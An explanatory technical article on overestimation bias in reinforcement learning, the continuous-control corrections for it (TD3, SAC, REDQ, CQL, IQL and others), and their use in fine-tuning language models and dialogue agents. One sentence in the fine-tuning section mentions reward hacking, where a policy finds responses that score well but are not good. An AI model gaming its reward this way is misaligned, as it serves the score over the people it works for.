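# Overestimation-bias corrections from continuous control in language model fine-tuning

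## What is overestimation bias, and why does maximising an estimate cause it?

Overestimation bias is the tendency of an estimate to exceed the true value for the options a learner picks because their estimates are high. It arises whenever a system scores its options imperfectly and takes the one with the highest score, since that score is usually partly due to an error in the option's favour. The bias can ruin training in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and researchers who train robots and simulated bodies have standard corrections for it. Some developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning now use these corrections too. Whether the corrections help there depends on what a given method estimates and how hard the training pushes that estimate upward.

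### States, actions and values

In each state, a reinforcement learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next state. The policy, or actor, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. The return is the sum of all rewards from some point onward, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

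Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Turning the heater on in a cold room brings no immediate reward but leads to reward later, so the learner needs some measure of what an action leads to.

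Two such measures are used throughout the field. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Their difference, Q minus V, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state. The true values are unknown, so the learner trains a critic, a model that estimates V or Q.

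True action values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. To train on this relation, a critic takes the reward it observes after one step, adds its own discounted estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate toward the sum. Training an estimate on targets that contain another estimate is called bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo method instead waits until the episode ends and trains on the observed return. Q-learning, the classic bootstrapping algorithm, assumes that the learner will take the best next action. Its target is therefore r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and taking this maximum over all actions a′ causes overestimation bias.

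Text generation fits the same scheme in two ways. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the token-by-token version, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. Many implementations instead treat the complete response as a single action.

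| | Simulated walking robot | Text, one token at a time | Text, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and speeds | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt |
| Action | Forces at the joints | Next token | Complete response |
| Next state | Set by physics | Same text, one token longer | None |
| Reward | At every step | Usually one score at the end | One score |

Developers nearly always set γ to 1 for text, because responses are finite and each score applies to a whole response. The case in the last column has no next state to bootstrap from, so the only number left to overestimate is the score itself.

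### Ten equal actions

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true value of exactly 0, and a critic estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because choosing the highest estimate selects the largest error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses this set-up to show that the bias grows with the number of actions. The bias is about 0.56 with two actions and about 2.5 with a hundred.

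If we add a second critic with its own independent errors, we can choose the action using the first critic's estimates and score it using the second's. The second critic's error did not affect the choice, so the score averages 0. Van Hasselt introduced this separation of choosing from scoring in *Double Q-learning* (2010). He connected the overestimation bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

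A third option is to choose with the first critic and score with the smaller of the two estimates, which averages about −0.05. The first critic's estimate is the highest of ten draws, and the second critic's single fresh draw exceeds it only one time in eleven. So the minimum is nearly always the second critic's unbiased estimate, and is occasionally lower. Clipped double Q-learning, a standard correction in robot control, uses this rule.

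Both corrected averages assume that the two critics' errors are independent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the second critic's score for the chosen action averages 1.54 × ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, about 1.23 of the original 1.54 bias remains, and if the critics make identical errors, the second critic removes none of it.

They also depend on the ten values being equal. If one action is better than the rest by far more than the size of the errors, it is always chosen and its estimate is right on average, so there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) first described the effect in Q-learning, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, and covered both cases. They assumed errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. For n equally good actions, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.82ε for ten. When the error ranges of the best and second-best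 actions do not overlap, the overestimate is zero. They expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and small in board games, where few moves are good. Text presumably has both kinds of state, since very few tokens can follow "The capital of France is", while an essay can open in hundreds of ways.

Separate scoring can underestimate the maximum when the actions' true values differ. The first critic sometimes selects an inferior action, which the second critic then scores at its lower value. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average and can lie below it.

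Overestimation does not require random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions share the same true value, and the estimation errors average zero across the actions but have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. For ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free samples of a known function and still got overestimates nearly everywhere. The more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample, did worse because its errors between samples were larger. This suggests that using a bigger network may not remove the bias.

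### How the error travels

A single overestimate might do little harm, but bootstrapping spreads it to earlier states. For example, suppose every reward in a chain of states is 0, and each state offers ten actions that all lead to the same next state. The true values are all 0, but the highest estimate at the end of the chain averages 1.54. The target for the state before it includes γ × 1.54, and taking the maximum over that state's own fresh errors adds another 1.54, so its bias is γ × 1.54 + 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the bias levels off at 15.4 as the chain gets longer. With γ = 1, the usual setting for text, it grows by 1.54 at every step. Real critics accumulate less bias than this because their errors are not fresh at every state and their actions are rarely all equal in value, but the bias is still upward.

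*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes in general form how errors accumulate in a bootstrapped critic. Each update leaves a small error in the Bellman equation, so the critic estimates the expected return minus the discounted sum of future errors. This sum can be large when the discount factor γ is near 1.

If the errors raised every value by the same amount, the ranking of actions would stay the same and the policy would be no worse. In practice the errors differ from state to state, and bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are worth reaching. Even small errors can cause learning to fail when the reward is many steps away. In an unfavourable case with five actions and sixty steps to a reward of 1, Thrun and Schwartz expected Q-learning to fail unless ε stayed below about 0.0094. In their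 simulated robot task, one type of network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1.

Overestimation also occurs in deep reinforcement learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, on Atari video games and compared its value estimates with the discounted returns its finished policies collected. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they plotted, and far too high in two. In those two games, scores dropped when the overestimation began during training. Separating the choice of an action from the estimate of its value during training brought the estimates close to the truth and raised scores on several games, which is good evidence that the bias had been lowering scores.

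### A policy can do the maximum's work

A robot's joint accepts any force within a range, so there is no finite list of actions to take a maximum over. Actor-critic methods for continuous control instead compute which small change in the action would increase the critic's score, Q, and adjust the policy in that direction. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that overestimation bias still occurs, even though the formula contains no maximum.

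The argument compares two small updates from the same starting policy. One follows the gradient of the critic's estimate, and the other follows the gradient of the true Q, which is not available to the learner.

- The critic rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, because the first update went straight up the critic's own slope.
- By the same reasoning, the second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's.
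- Suppose the critic does not, on average, underrate the second policy. Then its score for the first is at least the second's true value, which is at least the first's true value.

So the critic overestimates the value of the policy that training has just produced. This conclusion depends on the assumption in the last step, and a critic whose estimates start too low may not overestimate for a while. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore also measured the effect on two simulated bodies, a walker and a hopper. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes. They also describe a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a bad action, the policy shifts toward that action, and the next round of targets is computed using the shifted policy.

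Overestimation bias can arise without an explicit maximum. Any training that moves a policy toward high estimates will tend to favour actions whose estimates are too high, and stronger optimisation increases this tendency.

### How developers fine-tune language models

The oldest of the common recipes starts from preference data. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an output layer that produces a single number, then learns to score responses so that the preferred one comes out ahead. In the standard Bradley-Terry form, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only differences count: adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore overestimates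 a response only relative to other responses. Training then pushes the policy toward high scores, minus a KL penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the KL term measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy will find responses that score well but are not good, which is a form of reward hacking.

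PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made this recipe famous. It trains a critic, typically another full-sized language model, to predict V at every token. Lambert describes the critic as a learned baseline. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the return that followed a token, and the difference serves as the token's advantage. PPO usually also uses the critic's predictions for later tokens when computing advantages, so it partly bootstraps. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. To limit the size of each policy step, PPO maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A), where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, A is the advantage and c is a small constant. This minimum is unrelated to taking the lower of two value estimates.

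GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Sampling many responses to one prompt is much easier for a language model than the equivalent is for a robot, and leaving out the critic saves a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues describe such critic-free methods as the default in language model training.

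The reward need not come from a learned model. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code, it can run tests. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, used such verifiable rewards in a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 gained its reasoning ability from large-scale training with them. For several 2026 models, developers trained separate specialists with heavy reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model. Many reasoning runs also omit the KL penalty.

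Across these methods, three kinds of learned estimate could be too high. A Q-function over text predicts the return for each possible next token, and a system can use it to choose tokens as Q-learning chooses actions. A PPO critic predicts the return from a partial response, and PPO uses that prediction to compute advantages. A reward model scores the finished response, and the policy is trained directly to raise that score.

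## How do TD3, SAC and offline RL correct it?

A critic's errors affect both the targets it trains on and the score that the policy learns to maximize. Methods from continuous control correct the errors in one or both. Most train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. When training is limited to a fixed dataset, other methods lower the estimates for actions missing from the data or avoid using those estimates.

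### Why double Q-learning was not enough

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values. It updates each table by choosing the next action with that table and scoring it with the other. Double DQN, the deep version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari games, gets its second estimate with little extra computation because DQN already keeps a target network. This network is an older copy of the critic that supplies the training targets so that they do not shift at every step. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and scores it with the older copy.

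Fujimoto and colleagues tried the same idea in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method for continuous control. The current policy chose the next action, and the target network, an older copy of the critic, scored it. On the simulated hopper and walker, this modified method overestimated about as much as plain DDPG. An actor-critic policy changes slowly, so the current critic and its older copy stay nearly alike and make nearly the same errors, which leaves almost all of the bias in place.

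They then tried the original form of double Q-learning, with two policies and two separately trained critics. Each policy is trained to maximize its own critic's estimate, and each critic's target uses the other critic's estimate. This reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. The critics learn from the same stored experience and are used in each other's targets, so their errors are not independent. In some states, the second critic's estimate for the first policy's action is even higher than the first critic's, which is probably already too high because the policy was trained to maximize it.

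### TD3

The remedy was to use the first critic's estimate as a ceiling on the second's:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Clipped double Q-learning computes the target from the lower of two critics' estimates. If the second critic's estimate is higher than the first's, the target is the ordinary one, so the second critic adds no new overestimation. If it is lower, the target uses that lower estimate instead. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) combines this method with two other changes. One training step goes as follows.

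1. The policy acts in the simulator with some random noise, and the learner stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The learner draws 100 stored transitions. For each one, a slow-moving copy of the policy proposes the next action a′, and the learner adds a small random disturbance to it.
3. Slow-moving copies of the two critics score a′, and the lower score goes into the target y.
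4. Both critics move toward y.
5. On every second step, the policy moves uphill on the first critic's estimate, and the slow-moving copies move 0.5% of the way toward the current networks.

The disturbance in the second step is called target smoothing. A policy that always outputs the same action for a given state can settle on a narrow peak in the critic's estimate that may exist only because of an error. Scoring slightly different actions each time averages the estimate over nearby actions, which flattens the peak.

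The delay in the fifth step came from an experiment on the Hopper task. When the policy was held fixed, value estimates converged to similar levels whether the target networks changed quickly or slowly, but when the policy trained on those estimates, fast-changing targets made them diverge. Updating the policy less often gives the critics time to reduce their errors before each policy update.

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can push the target below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error because, unlike overestimation, it does not set off a feedback loop. When the critic underrates an action, the policy moves away from it, so the low value mostly stays out of later targets, although the learner may never discover that the action was good. They also favour the minimum because its expected value falls as the estimates get noisier, which steers the policy towards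 states whose values the critics can estimate reliably.

The TD3 paper proves that clipped double Q-learning converges to the correct values in problems small enough to store every value in a table. The proof relies on both critics training toward the same target, which shrinks the gap between them with every update until taking the minimum makes no difference. Neural networks may not converge in this way, but with them too, the correction can be no larger than the gap between the two critics' estimates.

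Fujimoto and colleagues repeated their comparison of estimated values with actual returns and found that clipped double Q-learning removed much of DDPG's overestimation. They also ran ablations of TD3 on four simulated bodies. The scores below are average returns late in training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
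| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed policy updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum lowered the score by 80% on Ant, a four-legged body, and by more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. It did not lower the score on HalfCheetah, where the weakest correction, Double DQN, scored highest. Adding only the minimum to a retuned DDPG raised the Ant score from 564 to 3,819 but lowered the HalfCheetah score from 8,401 to 6,470. The code and settings were the same, so whether the minimum helped depended on the body.

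### SAC

Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a reward for randomness. In the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the target is

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

where the learner draws a′ from the policy π. The last term is larger for less probable actions, and its average is α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward, and SAC adjusts it during training to hold the entropy near a chosen level. The critic therefore estimates a "soft" value, meaning future reward plus future entropy.

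The entropy term also weakens the selection that causes overestimation. SAC trains the policy toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so actions with similar estimates get similar probabilities. In the ten-action example with α = 1, a policy with exactly these probabilities would overestimate the soft value by less than 0.5, compared with 1.54 for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. As α falls toward 0, the bias approaches 1.54.

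SAC also uses the minimum of the two critics to train its policy, while TD3 trains its policy on the first critic alone. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC could learn to control even a 21-dimensional humanoid with a single critic, but that two critics made training much faster, especially on harder tasks. With SAC, a small four-legged robot also learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

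### More than two critics

If the lower of two estimates helps, the lowest of many might help more. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, worked out what happens. Their method finds the lowest of N estimates for each action and then takes the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. They assumed, as Thrun and Schwartz had, that M actions are equally good and that independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. The bias in the target is then

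γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k / (k + 1/N) for k = 1 to M

For ten actions and γ = 1, this gives a bias of 0.82ε with one critic, 0.46ε with two, 0.19ε with three, almost exactly 0 with four and −0.50ε with ten. For two actions, two critics already make the bias slightly negative. The right number of critics depends on how many good options a state offers, which varies between states and isn't known in advance.

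The bias depends on the order of the steps. In the ten-action example, choosing an action with one critic and then taking the lower of two scores left almost no bias. Taking the minimum for each action first and then the maximum across actions leaves a clearly positive bias with two critics, because the maximum selects the action whose minimum happens to be too high.

Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin on Mountain Car, a standard problem where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added noise to the rewards. With little noise, all the algorithms did about equally well. As the noise grew, the others became much less stable than Maxmin, and at the highest level ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. On seven small video games, Maxmin did as well as or better than the alternatives. In two of them, using more critics slowed early learning but improved final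 scores. The researchers also used a toy problem to show that overestimation can speed learning when the uncertain options are good.

#### A minimum is a penalty on disagreement

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation that clarifies what a minimum does. If N critics' estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

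E[minimum] ≈ m − β_N σ, with β_N = Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations, and π is the constant 3.14. The coefficient β_N is about 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.03 for five hundred. The exact figure for ten is 1.54. A minimum over an ensemble is therefore close to the ensemble's average minus β_N standard deviations. Adding critics increases this penalty, but the increase per critic shrinks quickly. Some online methods instead add the deviation to the average, which encourages the learner to try actions it is unsure about.

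The σ in this formula is the spread between critics, which can be much smaller than their errors. Suppose each critic's error has standard deviation 1 and any two critics' errors have correlation 0.8. The spread is then √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, so ten critics lower the estimate by about 0.69 on average, instead of the 1.54 they would if their errors were independent. Adding more critics does not remove the error they all share.

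#### REDQ

Maxmin's single setting, N, controls both how noisy and how pessimistic the estimate is. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) controls the two separately. It trains N = 10 critics, and for each update it draws two of them (M = 2) at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It trains the policy to maximize the average of all ten estimates.

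Chen and colleagues proved that, when the critics' errors are independent with mean zero, the expected bias of the target depends only on M, not on N. The bias is zero or positive when M = 1 and never increases as M grows. If the errors have an upper limit, the bias becomes negative once M is large enough. Increasing N makes the ensemble's average less noisy.

REDQ was designed to learn more from each step of experience, so it makes twenty updates per simulator step, where SAC normally makes one. Reusing data this heavily lets errors build up. In the REDQ paper's tests, SAC with twenty updates per step learned poorly on the two hardest simulated bodies, and its bias fluctuated during training and varied widely between states. REDQ's bias was slightly negative for most of training, and uniform enough to have little effect on the ranking of actions. An ensemble of ten without any minimum did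 better than SAC with twenty updates but worse than REDQ, so the ensemble and the minimum both contributed.

The Ant experiments also showed that the target can be too pessimistic. Performance was best at M = 2. When the target used the minimum of the whole ensemble, as in Maxmin, using more than three critics made the estimates so low that training became unstable. Lan and colleagues had used up to nine critics on their games. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the action space, because the games have only a handful of actions, while Ant's actions are continuous and high-dimensional. A policy updated by gradient steps also only approximates the maximum over actions, so it presumably causes less overestimation to correct.

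These critics have only two hidden layers of 256 units each, so using ten of them is practical. Even so, *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes REDQ as computationally intensive and explores ways to use a smaller ensemble. Ten critics the size of a language model would require far more compute.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online RL, when the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it, the worse-than-expected result enters the replay buffer, and the critic's estimate comes down. Offline RL lacks this correction because the policy can't collect new data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The dataset supplies s′, but the policy being trained supplies a′, and the critic has been trained only on actions in the dataset. Because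 the policy is trained to maximize the critic's estimates, it drifts toward out-of-distribution actions with wrongly high estimates, and bootstrapping spreads those errors to earlier states.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents on stored data from a maze where no policy could earn more than 1,000. As the dataset became smaller and less varied, the predicted values rose, while the returns of the resulting policies stayed low. In another test, he removed every leftward move from the data. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and could not reach either of two goals, while a version that lowered the values of actions absent from the data reached both.

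A frozen reward model has much the same problem, because nothing corrects its scores for kinds of responses that were not in its training data.

#### Restricting the policy

The earliest deep methods for this problem kept the policy close to the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup published in 2019, trains a generative model to imitate the dataset's actions. At each state, BCQ draws ten candidate actions from this model, adjusts each one slightly, and scores it with a weighted average of two critics' estimates, giving weight 0.75 to the lower one. It then picks the candidate with the highest score, so it maximizes only over actions that resemble the data.

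Such methods depend on an accurate model of how the data arose. An and colleagues also object that these methods exclude every unfamiliar action, good or bad, and so often produce policies that stay too close to mediocre data. They argue that the policy should be free to take an unfamiliar action if the critics can predict its value with confidence.

#### SAC-N and EDAC

Their alternative, SAC-N, is SAC with N critics instead of two. It uses the minimum over all N critics both in the target and as the value the policy is trained to maximize. Nothing else keeps the policy close to the data. This works because training pushes the critics' estimates together for actions in the dataset but not for other actions. An and colleagues confirmed this with ten critics trained on data from a simulated cheetah. Throughout training, the gap between the ensemble's average and its minimum was much larger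 for random actions than for dataset actions, and this difference grew with N. With enough critics, SAC-N beat the best earlier method by a wide margin on two standard datasets generated by mediocre policies.

On the hopper-medium dataset, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the critics' estimates. Suppose all critics give the same estimate for a dataset action a, and consider a nearby action a + kw, a small distance k away in direction w. Each critic's estimate changes by roughly k times its slope in that direction. If the critics have the same slope along w, their estimates still match at a + kw, and taking the minimum applies no penalty, even though no data support the estimate. A single such direction is enough to let the policy move away from the data without penalty.

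Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) adds a term to the critics' loss that makes their gradients at dataset actions point in different directions, so that their value estimates diverge as soon as the policy leaves the data in any direction. This cut the number of critics to about a tenth of what SAC-N used. SAC-N's computational demands are still a research concern, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

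#### CQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not rely on disagreement and can work with a single critic. Kumar and colleagues add two terms to the critic's usual loss:

minimise λ ( E[Q(s, a)] for a from the policy − E[Q(s, a)] for a from the data ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

The first term pushes down the estimates of actions the policy favours, the second pushes up the estimates of actions in the dataset, and the last is the ordinary error against the target y. The weight λ sets the strength of the pessimism. The common practical version replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a) over all actions. This is a smooth version of the maximum, so the term pushes down most strongly on the actions with the highest current estimates.

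The effect is easy to calculate for a single state if the critic can store any value for each action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − λ ( π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1 )

where π_D is the policy that produced the data. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the new policy has reversed these proportions. CQL lowers its estimate for B by 8λ and raises its estimate for A by 0.89λ. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the value falls by 7.1λ. For a policy that picks A and B equally often the fall is 1.8λ, and for one that copies the data it is zero. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average reduction as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart they are. CQL's pessimism therefore resembles the KL penalty in language model training,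 which is also zero at the reference policy and grows as the policy leaves it.

CQL can still overestimate individual actions in the data, as it does with A in this example. Kumar and colleagues proved only that the average estimate under the policy lies below the policy's true value if λ is large enough. The λ required shrinks as the dataset grows. Without the second term, every estimate would be a lower bound, but the bound would be much looser. On many benchmark tasks, CQL's policies earned two to five times the return of earlier methods.

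CQL and SAC-N lower value estimates for different reasons. CQL lowers an action's value when the policy chooses the action more often than it appears in the data, even if its value would be easy to predict. SAC-N lowers the value when its critics' estimates differ, so it applies almost no penalty when the estimates are similar but wrong. SAC-N's better scores suggest that CQL's rule was often too strict for simulated bodies, where similar forces tend to have similar effects. SAC-N could lose that advantage in tasks where a small change in the action completely changes the outcome.

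#### IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021, never asks the critic about an action outside the dataset. It trains a separate state value V(s) by comparing it with the estimates of the dataset's actions:

minimise E[ w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ], with w = τ if Q(s, a) > V(s), and w = 1 − τ otherwise

With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary regression, and V(s) converges to the average of Q over the dataset's actions. With a larger τ, the loss weights errors more heavily when V(s) is below Q than when it is above, so V(s) moves upward to a value called an expectile. IQL then trains Q on the target r + γV(s′), which contains no a′. To obtain a policy, it imitates the dataset's actions, with weights that increase exponentially with advantage.

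If half the actions in the data at a state have value 0 and half have value 1, V(s) equals τ, so τ = 0.9 gives V(s) = 0.9. If only a tenth of the actions have value 1, τ = 0.9 gives V(s) = 0.5. An upper expectile is a soft maximum over the actions in the data, and high-value actions raise it less when they are rare.

IQL's expectile protects against overestimation only by leaving out actions that are not in the dataset. IQL appears in lists of pessimistic methods, but the expectile subtracts no penalty, and with τ above 0.5, V(s) is higher than the average value of the dataset's actions. Overestimation bias remains among those actions. If a state has many equally good dataset actions and the critic's errors have standard deviation 1, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is too high by about 0.86. IQL reduces this bias as TD3 does, by using the lower of two critics when it trains V.

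### Two methods from 2026

Clipped double Q-learning is still the starting point for new work in control. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAC's two critics but makes each one predict a standard deviation σ as well as an average return. The method lowers each estimate by a random multiple of its σ before taking the minimum. The multiple is the absolute value of a random draw, and if that draw has variance 1, the reduction averages 0.80σ. The policy is trained to maximize an estimate lowered in the same way, and the critics' training gives less weight to uncertain transitions. The paper reports results equal to or better than existing methods on eight simulated tasks. One weakness is that σ measures how much returns vary, and returns can vary for reasons unrelated to the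 critic's error.

Gao and colleagues also warn that too large a penalty can make a worse action look better, though this does not happen in their example. The two actions have true values of 1 and 2, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers the better action's estimate from 2.1 to 1.6, which is still above the other action's 1.0. The penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order.

The second method is closer to how developers train language models, because it starts from a policy that has already learned by imitation. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He et al., 2026) fine-tunes robot arms' policies with a REDQ-style critic. It uses the minimum over a random subset of critics both in the target and as the score the policy is trained to increase. No term keeps the policy near the demonstrations or its starting point, but the method limits how far the policy's actions may change from one episode to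 the next. On seven manipulation tasks, it reached an average completion score of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the best alternative.

Tang and colleagues needed the limit because pessimism alone was not enough. On a difficult task in which the arm hangs up a tool, the imitation policy succeeded about half the time. When they trained it against the pessimistic critic without the limit, success fell to zero before recovering. Adding a term that pulled the policy toward the demonstrations shortened the collapse but did not prevent it. They then froze a well-trained critic and moved the policy along that critic's gradient. A step 0.01% the size of the policy's parameters halved the success rate, while random steps that changed the actions by the same amount did less damage. This would be expected if the gradient leads toward actions the critic overrates, but it does not prove that the estimates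 there were too high.

### The corrections compared

| Method | What it lowers | What it assumes about errors | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Nothing directly; a second critic scores the chosen action | The two critics' errors are independent | A second critic; some underestimation |
| TD3 | The target, to the lower of two critics | Critics disagree where they are wrong; low estimates do less harm than high ones | A second critic; lower scores on some tasks |
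| SAC | The target and the policy's score, to the lower of two critics | As for TD3 | A second critic; an entropy level to choose |
| Maxmin | Every action's estimate, to the lowest of N | Errors are independent, and N suits the number of good actions | N critics; strong underestimation if N is too large |
| REDQ | The target, to the lower of two critics drawn from ten | Errors are independent, with mean zero | Ten critics, usually with twenty updates per step |
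| SAC-N | The target and the policy's score, to the lowest of N | Critics disagree on actions outside the data | Up to 500 critics |
| EDAC | As for SAC-N | Critics disagree outside the data only if trained to | About a tenth as many critics; an extra loss term |
| BCQ | Mainly nothing; it excludes actions unlike the data | Estimates are reliable near the data | A generative model; policies that stay close to the data |
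| CQL | Actions that the policy takes more often than the data do | Estimates are too high where data are scarce | A weight to tune; lower values for good but rare actions |
| IQL | Mainly nothing; it never consults actions outside the data | Estimates for the data's own actions are reliable | An expectile to tune; no search beyond the data's actions |

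## How have these corrections been used in Q-learning on text?

Since 2019, researchers have tried most of these corrections on text, mainly to train chatbots and simple agents from recorded conversations. They have rarely tested the minimum of two critics by itself. Their experiments give better evidence on the related question of which actions the critic should score.

### A vocabulary of 50,000 actions

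Text seems like a hard case for Q-learning because each state has so many possible actions. A language model's vocabulary often has about 50,000 tokens. If they all had the same true value and the critic's errors were independent standard normal draws, the highest error would average about 4.2, compared with 1.54 for ten actions. If the action is instead a whole twenty-token reply, there are 50,000²⁰ possible actions, and the highest error would average about 20.6.

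A second critic also removes less of the bias when there are more actions. With two independent critics, Maxmin would lower the bias only from 4.2 to about 2.7. Removing it completely would take about sixteen critics, compared with about four when there are only ten actions.

In practice, the errors are correlated because a critic computes all 50,000 estimates from the same internal vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Tokens with similar meanings therefore tend to get similar estimates and similar errors. If the errors of any two tokens had a correlation of 0.8, the highest error would average 1.9, compared with 4.2 for independent errors. Most tokens would also turn the sentence into nonsense, and as long as the critic reliably gives those tokens low values, only plausible continuations can have the highest estimate.

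A fixed dataset makes it hard for the critic to estimate values reliably. Long passages rarely occur twice, so the data usually contain only one next token for each state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the critic has to estimate the values of the other 49,999 from what it learned in other states.

### Dropout in place of a second critic

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens on 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. The reward combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. The target for the critic was

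y = r + γ max over a′ of [ min over i of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ) ]

Each dᵢ is a separate pass through the network with dropout, which switches off a random part of it. For each token, the target uses the lowest estimate across these passes.

Jaques and colleagues did not train a second critic because it would need more memory and because they saw no clear way to obtain independent critics when all of them would start from the same pretrained language model. Dropout solves the memory problem, but its estimates are still not independent because all the passes use the same weights. An error in those weights will probably appear in most of the passes.

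People then chatted with the finished models and rated each on five qualities. The pessimistic version's ratings added up to 11.07. The paper gives a total of 11.91 for the same method without the minimum, but this is probably a misprint, because the five ratings add up to 10.92 and every other model's ratings match its printed total. With either total, the difference is well within the margins of error (about 1.6 and 1.8), so the minimum had no detectable effect on the ratings.

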